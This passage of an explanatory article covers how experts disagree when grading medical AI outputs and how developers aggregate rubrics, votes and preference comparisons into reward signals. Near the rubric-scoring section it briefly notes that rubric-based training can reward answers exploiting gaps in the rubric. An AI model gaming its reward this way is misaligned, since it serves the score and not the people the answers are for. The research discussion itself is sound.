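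The worst case seldom occurs in practice. Modern solvers routinely handle problems with millions of variables because they use each dead end to rule out large groups of combinations. *How to Identify Boundary Conditions with Contrasty Metric?* (2021) notes that engineers can also use automated solvers to check requirements about time. In the example, one guideline's chart has four paths and the other's has three, which makes only 12 combinations, and the patient's data usually leave just one. Five guidelines with ten paths each would make 100,000 combinations, which is still little work for a computer. The number of possible revisions grows faster, and Wilk and colleagues gave this as their reason for stopping at two guidelines.

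A divergence is harder to find than a contradiction. A solver that tests the original requirements for the ward door will report them as compatible, because a world without fires satisfies both. A program has to search for the boundary condition, the circumstances in which they cannot both be met. Degiovanni and colleagues do this by building a graph of all the ways to meet the goals, deleting the parts that contradict themselves, and working out which conditions the remaining graph excludes. *Structural Similarity of Boundary Conditions and an Efficient Local Search Algorithm* (2021) presents a faster type of search. Such programs can produce many redundant boundary conditions, so researchers have also developed measures for discarding some of them.

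These programs work only on requirements that someone has already written in logic. They can detect that the fire and wandering requirements conflict because both are in the formulas, but not that two experts mean different things by "independent" if the formula uses a single variable for it. Language tools can help before the requirements are translated into logic. Abbasi and colleagues report that such tools can detect ambiguous phrases and inconsistencies in written requirements, but that resolving them still takes human expertise.

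### Choosing which requirement gives way

*ACoRe* (2023) divides work on conflicts into three stages: finding them, assessing their likelihood and severity, and resolving them. Logic contributes most to the first. Once a solver has shown that nothing can satisfy all the requirements, the definition of divergence gives no reason to drop one rather than another, because under its second condition dropping any of them would restore consistency. For the patient with the clot, the expert who wrote the revision decided to give up the anticoagulant. A different expert might have preferred to lower the blood pressure first and then give the anticoagulant, a plan that the simplified charts could not express.

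If people rank their requirements, a computer can find the plan that sacrifices the least important ones. But when several experts each supply a ranking, someone must combine the rankings by voting, weighting or some other method.

Facts can narrow the choice. Dumbreck and colleagues compare two drug interactions that a guideline panel might mention. Most people with type 2 diabetes should take statins, which can damage muscle when combined with ciclosporin, a drug for some patients with rheumatoid arthritis. But only 1.4% of people with type 2 diabetes have rheumatoid arthritis, and few of those would take ciclosporin. The most common antidepressants can interact with the painkiller tramadol and cause a potentially fatal reaction. This combination is probably much more frequent, since over 27% of people with depression also have a painful condition, but the reaction seems to be rare and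 nobody has measured the risk well. Dumbreck and colleagues leave the panel to judge whether the second interaction deserves a warning.

Sometimes a third option makes the choice unnecessary. In one of the paper's two illustrative cases, a 63-year-old woman who recently had a heart attack needs an antidepressant. The recommended type would increase her risk of bleeding, because she takes aspirin and another drug against clots, and buys ibuprofen for her knees. Her doctor prescribes mirtazapine, which does not have this interaction but commonly causes weight gain, and her weight is already making her knees worse. A table of drug interactions would not show this conflict. She also turns down a drug to protect her stomach, because she is still getting used to taking five medicines for her heart.

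That solution is not available in the other case. A 72-year-old man with heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and kidney disease has just developed diabetes. His heart failure rules out one diabetes drug, another interacts with his anticoagulant, and a third, metformin, requires close monitoring because of his kidney disease. He could take the second drug if he changed his anticoagulant. Several of these plans are medically defensible, and they differ in how many new drugs he must start and how often he needs tests. He chooses metformin and puts off changing the anticoagulant because he does not want to start too many new drugs at once.

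## How far experts disagree about AI outputs

Once an AI system has produced a treatment plan, physicians can grade it, and researchers can count how often their grades differ. Suppose the woman's plan keeps her on naproxen and adds a drug to protect her stomach, and one criterion in the rubric is that the plan manages her risk of bleeding. One physician marks this criterion as met and another as not met. They may accept different amounts of risk. If her notes do not give the reason she takes aspirin, they may have assumed different reasons. Or one of them may have been tired and misread the plan. The researchers' count would include the disagreement whatever its cause.

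### HealthBench and its physicians

*Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) describes OpenAI's HealthBench as a set of 5,000 multi-turn health conversations. GPT-4.1 usually grades an AI system's replies using physicians' rubrics. To check its grading, OpenAI had physicians judge whether replies met particular criteria. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

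HealthBench's developers attributed the physicians' disagreements to ambiguous criteria and conversations, and to differences in specialty, tolerance for risk and preferred style of communication. Clearer wording could remove the ambiguity, but it would not change a physician's tolerance for risk. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) tried to measure how much the various sources contribute in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. They analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one conversation, one AI reply and one of 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

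Some of that disagreement would occur by chance. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two graders who did so at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. The physicians therefore disagreed only a little over a third less often than they would have by chance. Their disagreement also limits how well any automated grader can score. When two physicians disagree, the grader has to contradict one of them, so even an ideal grader could match at most about 89% of the individual judgments.

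Physicians also disagree when no AI is involved. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists reached 75.3% agreement overall but only 48% on borderline cases of abnormal cells.

### Dividing up the variance

If each judgment of "met" counts as 1 and each judgment of "not met" counts as 0, the variance of the judgments (their average squared distance from the mean) is about 0.18. Borgohain and Mariathas used variance decomposition to estimate how much of this variance is associated with the physician who made the judgment, how much with the criterion, and how much with neither.

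A small example with two physicians and two criteria shows the difference:

| Pattern | Physician A, criterion 1 | Physician A, criterion 2 | Physician B, criterion 1 | Physician B, criterion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is stricter | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Criterion 2 is harder to meet | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, the physician's identity predicts every judgment, so it accounts for all the variance. In the middle row, the criterion accounts for all of it. In the bottom row, each physician says "met" half the time and each criterion receives one "met", so all the variance is left unexplained.

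In the HealthBench data, the criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variance and the physician for 2.4%, and neither explained the remaining 81.8%. The physician's share was small because few physicians were much stricter or more lenient than the others. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the split rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. But physicians who are equally strict on average may still want different things. In the bottom row of the table, A might worry mostly about falls and B about bleeding.

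The 15.8% arises because replies meet some criteria more often than others, which need not cause disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed whether the physicians split, instead of what they decided, the criterion accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance, depending on the method. Criteria that called for a value judgment produced somewhat more splits than factual ones, but the criterion's wording and the reply's length together explained only about 1%. Rewriting the few most disputed criteria would therefore probably not help much.

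### What the remaining 82% contains

The remaining 82% of the variance includes differences between the replies as well as any disagreement among physicians, because the calculation does not account for which reply was being graded. If one reply tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and another does not, every physician may agree that only the first meets the criterion, but the difference between the two replies still counts toward the 82%.

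The split rate gives a rough idea of how large this part is. Two physicians grading the same case disagreed about 22% of the time, which corresponds to a variance of 0.11, or about 60% of the total. If this estimate is right, about 23 of the 82 percentage points come from differences between replies that the physicians agreed about. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the whole remainder to noise in the physicians' judgments, which seems too much.

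The remaining disagreement mixes stable differences of opinion between physicians with inconsistency in each physician's own grading, since a physician may give a different verdict on the same case a week later. Researchers can separate the two only by having the same physician grade a case twice, and nobody in the HealthBench data did. Also, 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders, so most splits are one against one, with no majority to show which verdict was unusual.

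Inconsistency could in principle explain every split. If all the physicians held the same view of every case, but each randomly gave the wrong verdict 13% of the time, two of them would split on about 22.5% of cases. That matches the rate in the data without any conflict of values.

Real physicians probably fall between this and perfect consistency. In a study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who re-examined biopsies with borderline abnormal cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. The researchers who rated the same research idea twice were also only moderately consistent. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that inconsistency might account for 20% to 40% of the remainder, but they have no repeated judgments to test this.

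The physicians were also applying criteria someone else had chosen. A cardiologist and a rheumatologist can agree that a plan stops the naproxen but disagree about whether it should. They would count as agreeing in the HealthBench data. So the split rate could be higher or lower than the rate at which experts' requirements conflict.

### Missing context and medical ambiguity

For some of the conversations, a separate group process among physicians had recorded what kind of uncertainty was present. "Reducible" uncertainty comes from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, and more information could resolve it. "Irreducible" uncertainty means that medicine itself has no clear answer. Borgohain and Mariathas compared these labels with how often graders split:

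| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share on which graders split | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | (baseline) |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Missing information more than doubles the odds that physicians will disagree. The odds of a split, meaning the number of cases with a split divided by the number without, are about 0.15 when there is no uncertainty and 0.39 when information is missing (reducible uncertainty), an odds ratio of 2.55. Genuine medical ambiguity seems to make no difference, but the data are compatible with an odds ratio from 0.82 to 1.25, so a small effect is still possible. A separate set of labels gives a similar result for missing information. Graders split on 35.3% of cases where the conversation lacked enough context and on 25.8% of cases where it had enough.

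The physicians were grading replies rather than deciding on treatment, which is probably why medical ambiguity did not divide them. If nobody knows whether a supplement works, physicians can still agree that a reply should make this clear, and that a particular reply does. But if a patient asks about a headache without giving her age or other symptoms, each grader has to imagine the patient. One may picture a healthy student and another a 79-year-old who has just fallen, so they may grade the same reply differently.

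The comparison is observational, however, because nobody added the missing facts to a conversation and had physicians grade it again. Conversations with missing context may involve criteria that are harder to apply, which could explain some of the apparent effect of missing context. For example, graders disagreed most often, on 30.0% of cases, in the part of HealthBench that tests whether a model asks for the information it needs.

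Borgohain and Mariathas add that the uncertainty labels explain only about 3% of the variance in whether graders split. Graders agreed on 72% of the cases labeled as having reducible uncertainty and split on 13% of those labeled as having none, so the label is a poor predictor for any one case. One reason may be that each label describes a whole conversation, while a missing fact may affect only some criteria. The patient's age, for example, might matter for judging whether a reply is safe but not whether it is polite.

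Nothing else tested predicted the splits well either. Medical specialty made little difference. A model using simple features such as word count scored 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and models using numerical summaries of the full text scored slightly below 0.5. Developers therefore can't yet use such tools to predict which criteria experts will dispute.

### When physicians decide how urgent a case is

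Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AcuityBench*, asked emergency physicians to make a medical decision instead of judging a reply. The physicians read descriptions of patients and chose one of four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. They could choose two neighbouring levels if both were reasonable. Each of the 667 cases received ratings from five physicians on a panel of 20.

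Linzmayer and colleagues separated clear cases from ambiguous ones by comparing every pair of ratings. A pair scored 0 if the ratings overlapped, 1 if they were one level apart, 4 if two levels apart and 9 if three. They classified a case as ambiguous if the average score was above 0.75. This is a fairly generous definition of consensus. If three physicians choose a doctor within 48 hours and two choose the emergency department, the average is 0.6 and the case counts as clear.

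Even so, 217 of the 667 cases rated by the panel were ambiguous, almost a third. The full benchmark has 914 cases, but the other 247 are consensus cases that took their labels from earlier datasets without new ratings by the panel, so counting them in the total would be misleading. Agreement across the 667 cases was 0.545, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It was 0.863 for the clear cases and 0.041 for the ambiguous ones, though a large gap is expected when researchers sort cases by how much people disagreed.

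Linzmayer and colleagues had already excluded 76 HealthBench conversations, eight because they were not in English and the others because they contained too little clinical information. One contained only the statement that an infant had been crying for two hours. Of the 230 HealthBench conversations the panel then rated, 61 were still ambiguous. Removing very vague cases therefore does not remove the disagreement, although a case can contain enough information for a reasonable decision and still lack the fact that would settle it.

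A review of 20 of the most ambiguous cases provides some evidence that physicians can understand a case the same way and still decide differently. For each case, GPT-5.4 received the panel's ratings, described the disagreement and chose a level of urgency. A physician rated every description at least 4 out of 5, but agreed with the model's choice in only 10 cases and with the panel's middle rating in six. These disagreements seem to reflect differences in how much risk people accept more than misunderstandings. But 20 cases is a small sample, and a reviewer may find a fluent explanation convincing even when it misses something.

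This may explain why medical ambiguity made no difference in HealthBench. Physicians can agree that a reply describes the uncertainty correctly but may still disagree when they have to decide whether the patient should go to hospital tonight.

### More specific criteria and broader ones

HealthBench's graders applied the same 34 criteria to many different conversations. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics that were more specific to each case. Its benchmark contains 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria, many of which name particular drugs, doses or test results. Two groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, graded the same replies by 11 models to 250 cases, which gave 82,500 pairs of decisions to compare.

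Zheng and colleagues measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight even if one is much more common, and equals 1 if the groups always agree. It averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on which model wrote the replies. In HealthBench, macro-F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across themes. Zheng and colleagues' more specific criteria may have helped raise agreement, but the studies also differ in language, cases and graders.

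The physicians often disagreed about replies that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or how to follow up. Suppose a criterion requires the woman's plan to state when she should call an ambulance, and the plan says "seek help if you get worse". Graders will disagree about whether this is enough, depending on how literally they read the criterion. The rubric's author could prevent this by requiring the plan to name at least one symptom for which she should call an ambulance.

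However, physicians who grade alike do not necessarily agree about what a reply should contain. Zheng and colleagues also asked physicians to write answers to 285 cases and had others grade them. The answers met only 34% of the criteria, or about ten out of 30. The writers disagreed with the rubric only if they left things out because they considered them unnecessary. They may instead have thought those things too obvious to mention.

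Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, used the same ten broad criteria for every kind of output, including accuracy, safety and empathy. Fifteen clinicians graded 200 AI outputs, which ranged from letters between doctors to health videos, and 50 replies by people identified as physicians on Reddit. They rated each criterion on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or marked it as not applicable.

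Two clinicians chose exactly the same answer 30.8% to 53.4% of the time, depending on which of the four types of task they were judging. When Cornelisse and colleagues combined "agree" with "strongly agree", and "disagree" with "strongly disagree", the figures rose to 59.3% to 79.6%. Clinicians therefore often differed only in how strongly they held the same opinion. But in the remaining 20% to 41% of comparisons, they either gave opposite opinions or disagreed about whether the criterion applied.

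An organiser can settle in advance which criteria apply. For letters between doctors, clinicians marked the criteria on references and on avoiding coercion as not applicable more than half the time. The final version of OMNI gives more guidance on choosing the relevant criteria before grading starts. Disagreement is harder to remove when it comes from the clinicians' private standards. Each clinician was instructed to imagine what an expert would have produced and to compare the output with that, but only three of the 15 were "very confident" that they could form such a standard. Most of the clinicians found a preparatory meeting with worked examples helpful, but the study did not test whether such meetings improve agreement.

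### Agreement outside medicine

Experts in other fields also disagree. GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests AI systems on tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compared pieces of work on the same task without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. OpenAI reported that two experts agreed about 71% of the time, and that its automated grader agreed with the experts about 66% of the time.

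Agreement among GDPval's experts seems lower than the 77.5% among HealthBench's physicians, but the physicians were more likely to agree by chance. GDPval's experts would agree half the time if they picked the better of two pieces of work at random, with no ties. HealthBench's physicians would agree by chance on about 65% of cases because they say "met" so often. After allowing for chance, GDPval's experts agreed at least as much as the physicians.

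Choosing between two financial reports is also a different task from grading them against a rubric, because the expert has to weigh all their strengths and weaknesses at once. Two accountants may agree that one report is more accurate and the other clearer, and still prefer different ones. A rubric with separate items for accuracy and clarity would record their agreement, but someone would then have to decide how much each item counts.

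### How much a better specification could remove

Graders split on about 1,640 (19%) of the 8,526 HealthBench cases with uncertainty labels. If the cases with reducible uncertainty had produced splits only as often as those with none, there would have been about 500 fewer. Roughly estimated, supplying the missing context and clarifying the wording might therefore remove up to about 30% of the splits.

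This is much more than the 3% of variance that the labels explain, because that figure measures how well the labels predict which individual cases will split. The 30% is the estimated share of splits that would disappear if missing information caused all the difference between the groups and somebody could supply it. Both assumptions are optimistic, since conversations with missing context may be harder to grade for other reasons, and some patients do not know the answers to a doctor's questions.

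The estimate also leaves out some possible improvements. A conversation that the physicians considered complete may still lack a fact that matters for one criterion. The people who write the criteria could also make them more precise, for example about which symptoms call for an ambulance, and decide beforehand which criteria apply. No study discussed here measured how many splits these changes would prevent. A researcher could find out by having two groups of physicians grade the same replies twice, giving only one group the missing facts and clearer criteria before the second round. The other group's grades would also show how often physicians contradict themselves.

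Most of the measured disagreement would remain unless those improvements have a large effect. More graders would make the average verdict more reliable where individual physicians are inconsistent, but they would not settle a stable difference of opinion. If the prompt states why the woman takes aspirin, her physicians no longer have to guess, but they may still disagree about whether less pain is worth the risk of bleeding.

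## Combining the experts' judgments into one target

Developers who train or grade an AI system usually need a single number for each output, even when experts disagree about it. Aggregation is any rule that turns several people's judgments into one. Developers mostly add up rubric points, count votes or fit a model to a large pool of comparisons. With any of these methods, they can settle a disagreement between experts without noticing it.

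### Adding up rubric points

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, explain how HealthBench scores an answer, using their own company's medical assistant. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Positive points are for things the answer should contain, and negative points are for faults. The score is:

score = (points of all the criteria that the answer meets) / (sum of the positive points in the rubric)

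In one example, a clinician asks about a patient with haemophilia, whose blood does not clot properly. The patient is bleeding into a joint, and his blood pressure is still falling after treatment with the missing clotting factor. The assistant recommends fluids and more clotting factor but does not tell the clinician to call for help.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
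| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor and gives a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The answer's points add up to −3, and the positive criteria are worth 25 points in total, so the score is −3/25, or −0.12. Ravichandran and colleagues raise negative scores to 0, which gives this answer the same score as one that met none of the positive criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026), a paper on training models with rubrics, allows HealthBench scores to be negative.

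If the assistant had opened by telling the clinician to call for help, the score would have been 17/25, or 0.68. That instruction is worth 20 points, more than the fluids and the dose together, because the rubric counts its absence twice. Most physicians would probably accept this, but somebody still had to choose how much each item counts relative to the others. Other weights are harder to defend. *OPD Before RL* prints part of the rubric for a person whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. An answer earns nine points for direct advice on posture and relieving the strain, and six for suggesting less texting and more phone calls. Another physician might never have thought of suggesting phone calls, but the score doesn't show that.

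The way a penalty is written also affects the score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns each HealthBench penalty into a credit for avoiding the fault, which adds the penalty's points to the denominator. The haemophilia answer would then earn 7 of 35 points, or 0.20 instead of −0.12, even though the experts' judgments of it are unchanged. Two answers to the same question stay in the same order because both gain the same number of points, but the order of two systems' averages can reverse because the differences between answers shrink most on questions with heavy penalties.

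Some developers use the same points to train a model. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) uses the normalised rubric score as the reward. The relative weights of the criteria then shape what the model learns to write, and training can also reward answers that exploit gaps in the rubric.

### Majorities that contradict each other

Voting seems safer because nobody has to choose weights. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used it to build a benchmark with over 60,000 criteria for what a doctor should ask a patient. Language models drafted the criteria, then three experts voted separately on each one. A criterion was kept if at least two experts voted for it.

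The same rule can fail badly for treatments. Suppose the woman develops a small blood clot in her leg, and three experts consider an anticoagulant and her anti-inflammatory painkiller, naproxen. Taking both increases the risk of bleeding. Expert 1 thinks she needs both and accepts the risk. Expert 2 wants only the anticoagulant. Expert 3 would watch the clot and wants only the painkiller.

| | Give the anticoagulant | Give the painkiller | Give both together |
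|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert's view is consistent, but the majority requires both drugs and forbids the combination. No plan can satisfy all three majority decisions.

A rubric could hide the contradiction. If the panel gives five points each to "includes the anticoagulant", "includes the painkiller" and "does not combine them", every expert's plan earns 10 of 15 points, the most any plan can earn. A developer who sees that no system scores above 67% might conclude that the systems need more training. If the weights are 7, 5 and 6 instead, prescribing only the anticoagulant scores highest, with 13 points, so whoever sets the weights has in effect chosen the treatment.

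Gong and colleagues' benchmark is less prone to this problem, because asking about one symptom rarely rules out asking about another. But each consultation is limited to 12 turns, so asking one question can still leave no room for another. After the vote, the team merged overlapping criteria and reworded them using the experts' comments. They don't describe checking at that stage whether a doctor could meet all the remaining criteria together.

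### List and Pettit's theorem

The contradiction is known as the discursive dilemma, and a cleverer way of counting votes would not remove it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no aggregation rule can satisfy a few modest conditions at once. The theorem applies when at least two people judge at least two separate propositions and a compound of them, such as "both", along with the negations. The conditions on the rule are:

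- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of views, as long as each person's own view is complete and consistent.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which view.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the individuals' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The group's judgments must also be complete (the group accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (it doesn't contradict itself) and closed under logic (it accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted).

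The example of the three experts shows why this is impossible for a panel of three. Anonymity and systematicity mean that the group's judgment on any proposition can depend only on how many experts accept it. Two experts accept "give the anticoagulant", two accept "give the painkiller" and two accept "do not give both". If two votes are enough, the group accepts all three propositions and contradicts itself. If two votes are not enough, the group rejects "do not give both" and so has to accept "give both", which contradicts its rejection of "give the anticoagulant".

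None of this discredits majority voting on a single question. In a later article with the same main title, List and Pettit recall Kenneth May's 1952 theorem. For a choice between two options, majority voting is the only procedure that works for any set of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively when a voter changes sides. The problem arises when questions are logically connected, as they are in almost any treatment plan.

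A panel can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up one of the conditions. It could give up systematicity by voting on each drug and accepting whatever follows. The woman would then receive both drugs, although two of the three experts consider that unsafe. If the panel votes on the combination first and the anticoagulant second, she gets the anticoagulant alone. If it votes on the painkiller second, she gets the painkiller alone. The chair who sets the order of voting therefore decides the treatment. The panel could also give up completeness and leave some questions open, but somebody would still have to decide what to prescribe.

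Universal domain may hold less often than it seems. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that majority voting is consistent if a group's members can be arranged in a row so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it stands on one side of everyone who rejects it. Experts who differ only in how much bleeding risk they accept might line up like this, with the most cautious prescribing neither drug, the next only the anticoagulant and the boldest both. The majority would then choose the anticoagulant alone, which is the middle expert's view. Experts 1, 2 and 3 can't be arranged this way because they disagree about the clot as well as the risk.

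### What a pooled reward model loses

Many developers do not ask experts to vote on criteria. They show people two outputs, ask which is better, and pool the answers. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, describe how developers fit a reward model to such comparisons. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer output y₁ to output y₂ for a prompt x is

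p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂))

where r is the reward. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Take 1,000 comparisons between two plans for the woman's joint pain. Plan A stops the naproxen and plan B continues it. If 600 of the choices favour plan A, the best fit makes its reward higher by ln(600/400), or about 0.41. At least three situations would produce these data:

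- 60% of the physicians always prefer plan A and 40% always prefer plan B.
- Every physician finds the choice difficult and picks plan A 60% of the time.
- The physicians agree that plan A suits patients who bleed easily and plan B suits the rest, but the prompt does not mention bleeding, and 60% of them pictured a patient who bleeds easily.

The reward model is the same in all three cases, but each calls for a different response. In the first, a system that always chooses the higher reward will recommend plan A to everyone, and the views of 40% of the physicians will not affect its choice. In the second, either plan would do. In the third, the developer should add the missing fact to the prompt. Physicians split on 22.5% of the HealthBench cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, so divided data like this are probably common.

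Pooling also discards how strongly people feel. Plan C replaces the naproxen tablets with an anti-inflammatory gel. Each group rates the plans from 0 to 10 and always picks the plan it rates higher:

| Plan | Rating by group 1 (60%) | Rating by group 2 (40%) | Average rating | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stop the naproxen | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| B: continue the tablets | 0 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
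| C: switch to a gel | 9 | 9 | 9 | 50% |

If every pair of plans is compared equally often, the fitted rewards rank them by the share of comparisons they win. Plan A therefore comes first, although group 2 considers it the worst possible plan and both groups would happily accept the gel. The comparisons don't record that group 1 only slightly prefers plan A to the gel.

A developer who knows which group each judgment came from could combine the judgments differently. Stanczak and colleagues suggest borrowing welfare functions from economics. An egalitarian function scores each plan by its lowest rating from any group, and a Nash function multiplies the groups' ratings. The gel scores highest on both here, as it does on the average. If each group rated the gel at only 5, plan A would have the highest average again, but the gel would still score highest on the other two functions. The developer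 therefore has to choose a welfare function, which requires deciding how much a majority may impose on a minority. The average and the egalitarian function also require a 9 from one group to mean the same as a 9 from the other. The Nash function does not, because doubling all of one group's ratings would not change the order of the plans. That order does, however, depend on what each group counts as a 0.

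Pareto efficiency doesn't avoid that decision. It requires only that nobody could gain without somebody else losing, and plans A, B and C all meet that requirement. Stanczak and colleagues also warn that a Pareto-efficient system can serve a minority badly if helping the minority would make the system even slightly worse for the majority.

### Options that do not fit on one scale

More data about the physicians would help only if their values could in principle be put on a common scale. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin denied that this is always possible. His view, called value pluralism, is that there are many ultimate values, such as liberty and equality, that they can conflict, and that no master value determines how much of one to give up for another.

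Ruth Chang, another philosopher, has defended a sharper argument about pairs of options. One plan lets the woman garden but with a higher risk of bleeding, and a safer plan leaves her in more pain. She has thought hard about both and finds neither better. If they were equally good, any small improvement to one would make it better than the other, so the safer plan with one tablet fewer a day would be better than the gardening plan. But she still finds neither better. The original plans were therefore not equally good, and none of "better", "worse" and "equal" describes them.

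Some philosophers conclude that such options cannot be compared. Chang thinks they can, but in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". On either view, a single number for each plan cannot represent the woman's judgment, because two numbers are always equal or one is larger.

Suppose physicians split evenly between the gardening plan and the safer plan, and 95% of them prefer an improved safer plan, with one tablet fewer, to the original safer plan. A Bradley–Terry reward model gives the gardening plan and the original safer plan equal rewards, so it predicts that 95% would also prefer the improved plan to the gardening plan. If the physicians still split about evenly between those two, the prediction is badly wrong, and one number per plan is not enough to predict their choices. This result would not prove Chang right, because physicians with firm but opposite preferences would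 also stay split.

A critic can answer that the woman may not know which plan is better. One tablet fewer would then be too small a change to overcome her doubt, even if there is a correct answer. This explains the case as well as Chang's account does, and we cannot tell from her choice which explanation is right.

A more practical reply is that any action amounts to a choice of weights. Whether or not the woman takes the naproxen, some set of weights would have recommended her choice. Someone who refuses to fix the weights can also end up worse off. She might start with the improved safer plan, switch to the gardening plan because it is no worse, and then switch to the original safer plan because it is no worse than the gardening plan. She would then be taking an extra tablet a day with no benefit. Fixed weights would prevent this, but so would a rule against accepting a plan worse than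 one she has already turned down.

The reply shows that a developer cannot avoid making trade-offs, but it does not show that correct weights existed before the developer chose them. Many sets of weights are consistent with a single decision but lead to different choices in the next one. If value pluralism is right, asking more experts will not reveal a true weight for pain against bleeding, and the developer should treat the weight as a decision that somebody has to defend.

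### Principles that collide

The problem remains with written principles. Their authors can list what they value without attaching numbers, but when two principles conflict, someone or something still has to decide between them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that the training algorithm and the people who rank a model's outputs then have considerable discretion.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such conflicts systematically. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Language models then wrote requests that set the two values in each pair against each other, including versions in which the user clearly favors one value. For example, one user wants a paragraph telling the company's board, without caveats, that moving to the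 cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. This produced over 410,000 requests.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0, for an answer that strongly opposes a value, to 6, for one that strongly favours it, and the researchers had each answer scored on it. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever of the two values divided the models more. In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, over 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

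Companies train their models on different principles, so these disagreements are not by themselves evidence of a fault in any company's document. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published model specification, the only detailed one available at the time. Three models from different companies judged whether each answer complied, and the majority decided. All five answers failed or were ambiguous for 9.7% of the requests where the OpenAI models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. When very different answers all fail, there may be no answer that would comply.

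Some cases seem to involve a divergence between principles that are compatible for most requests. For example, the specification told models to assume that users have good intentions, but also to withhold dangerous information. When a request could come from a researcher or from someone planning harm, helping breaks the second principle and refusing breaks the first.

In other cases the specification was too vague to rank the answers. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others only refused, but every answer counted as compliant.

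The judges also read the document differently. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 accepted the answer because nothing in it was false, but Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it as inaccurate because it left out established science.

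The percentages do not measure how often principles conflict in ordinary use, because the requests were designed to create conflicts. When all five models fail, the document may still be clear, and the models may share a flaw from similar training. Newer models have replaced the ones tested. The method is still useful for finding passages to rewrite, as long as a person then reads the requests, and it could also be applied to clinical guidelines.

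### Alternatives to a single score

A developer can instead rank the requirements, so that a lower one counts only when the higher ones are satisfied equally well. If avoiding serious bleeding comes first, treating the clot second and relieving pain third, this order narrows the panel's three plans to the single-drug ones. It selects the anticoagulant if that carries no more bleeding risk than the painkiller naproxen. If the anticoagulant carries even slightly more, the order selects naproxen and leaves the clot untreated. Hardly anyone wants a tiny difference in one risk to override everything below it, so people add thresholds, such as ignoring differences under 1%, and each threshold is another trade-off. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, uses a milder version. Breaking a non-negotiable criterion triggers a penalty score for one dimension of the agent's behaviour,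 but the final reward is still a weighted average of all the dimensions, so high enough scores on the others could make up for the violation, depending on the weights.

Conditional answers work well when experts have different situations in mind. A plan could recommend the anticoagulant if a scan shows the clot growing, and the painkiller alone if it does not. Experts 2 and 3 might both accept this plan if they disagreed only about the clot. However, the plan is longer and requires a scan, and the number of branches grows quickly with the number of conditions. When the experts disagree about values, the condition has to concern the woman's own priorities, for example "if you would accept some risk of bleeding for less pain". She then has to make a decision that her doctors could not agree on. It may be right to leave it to her, but she needs enough time and information.

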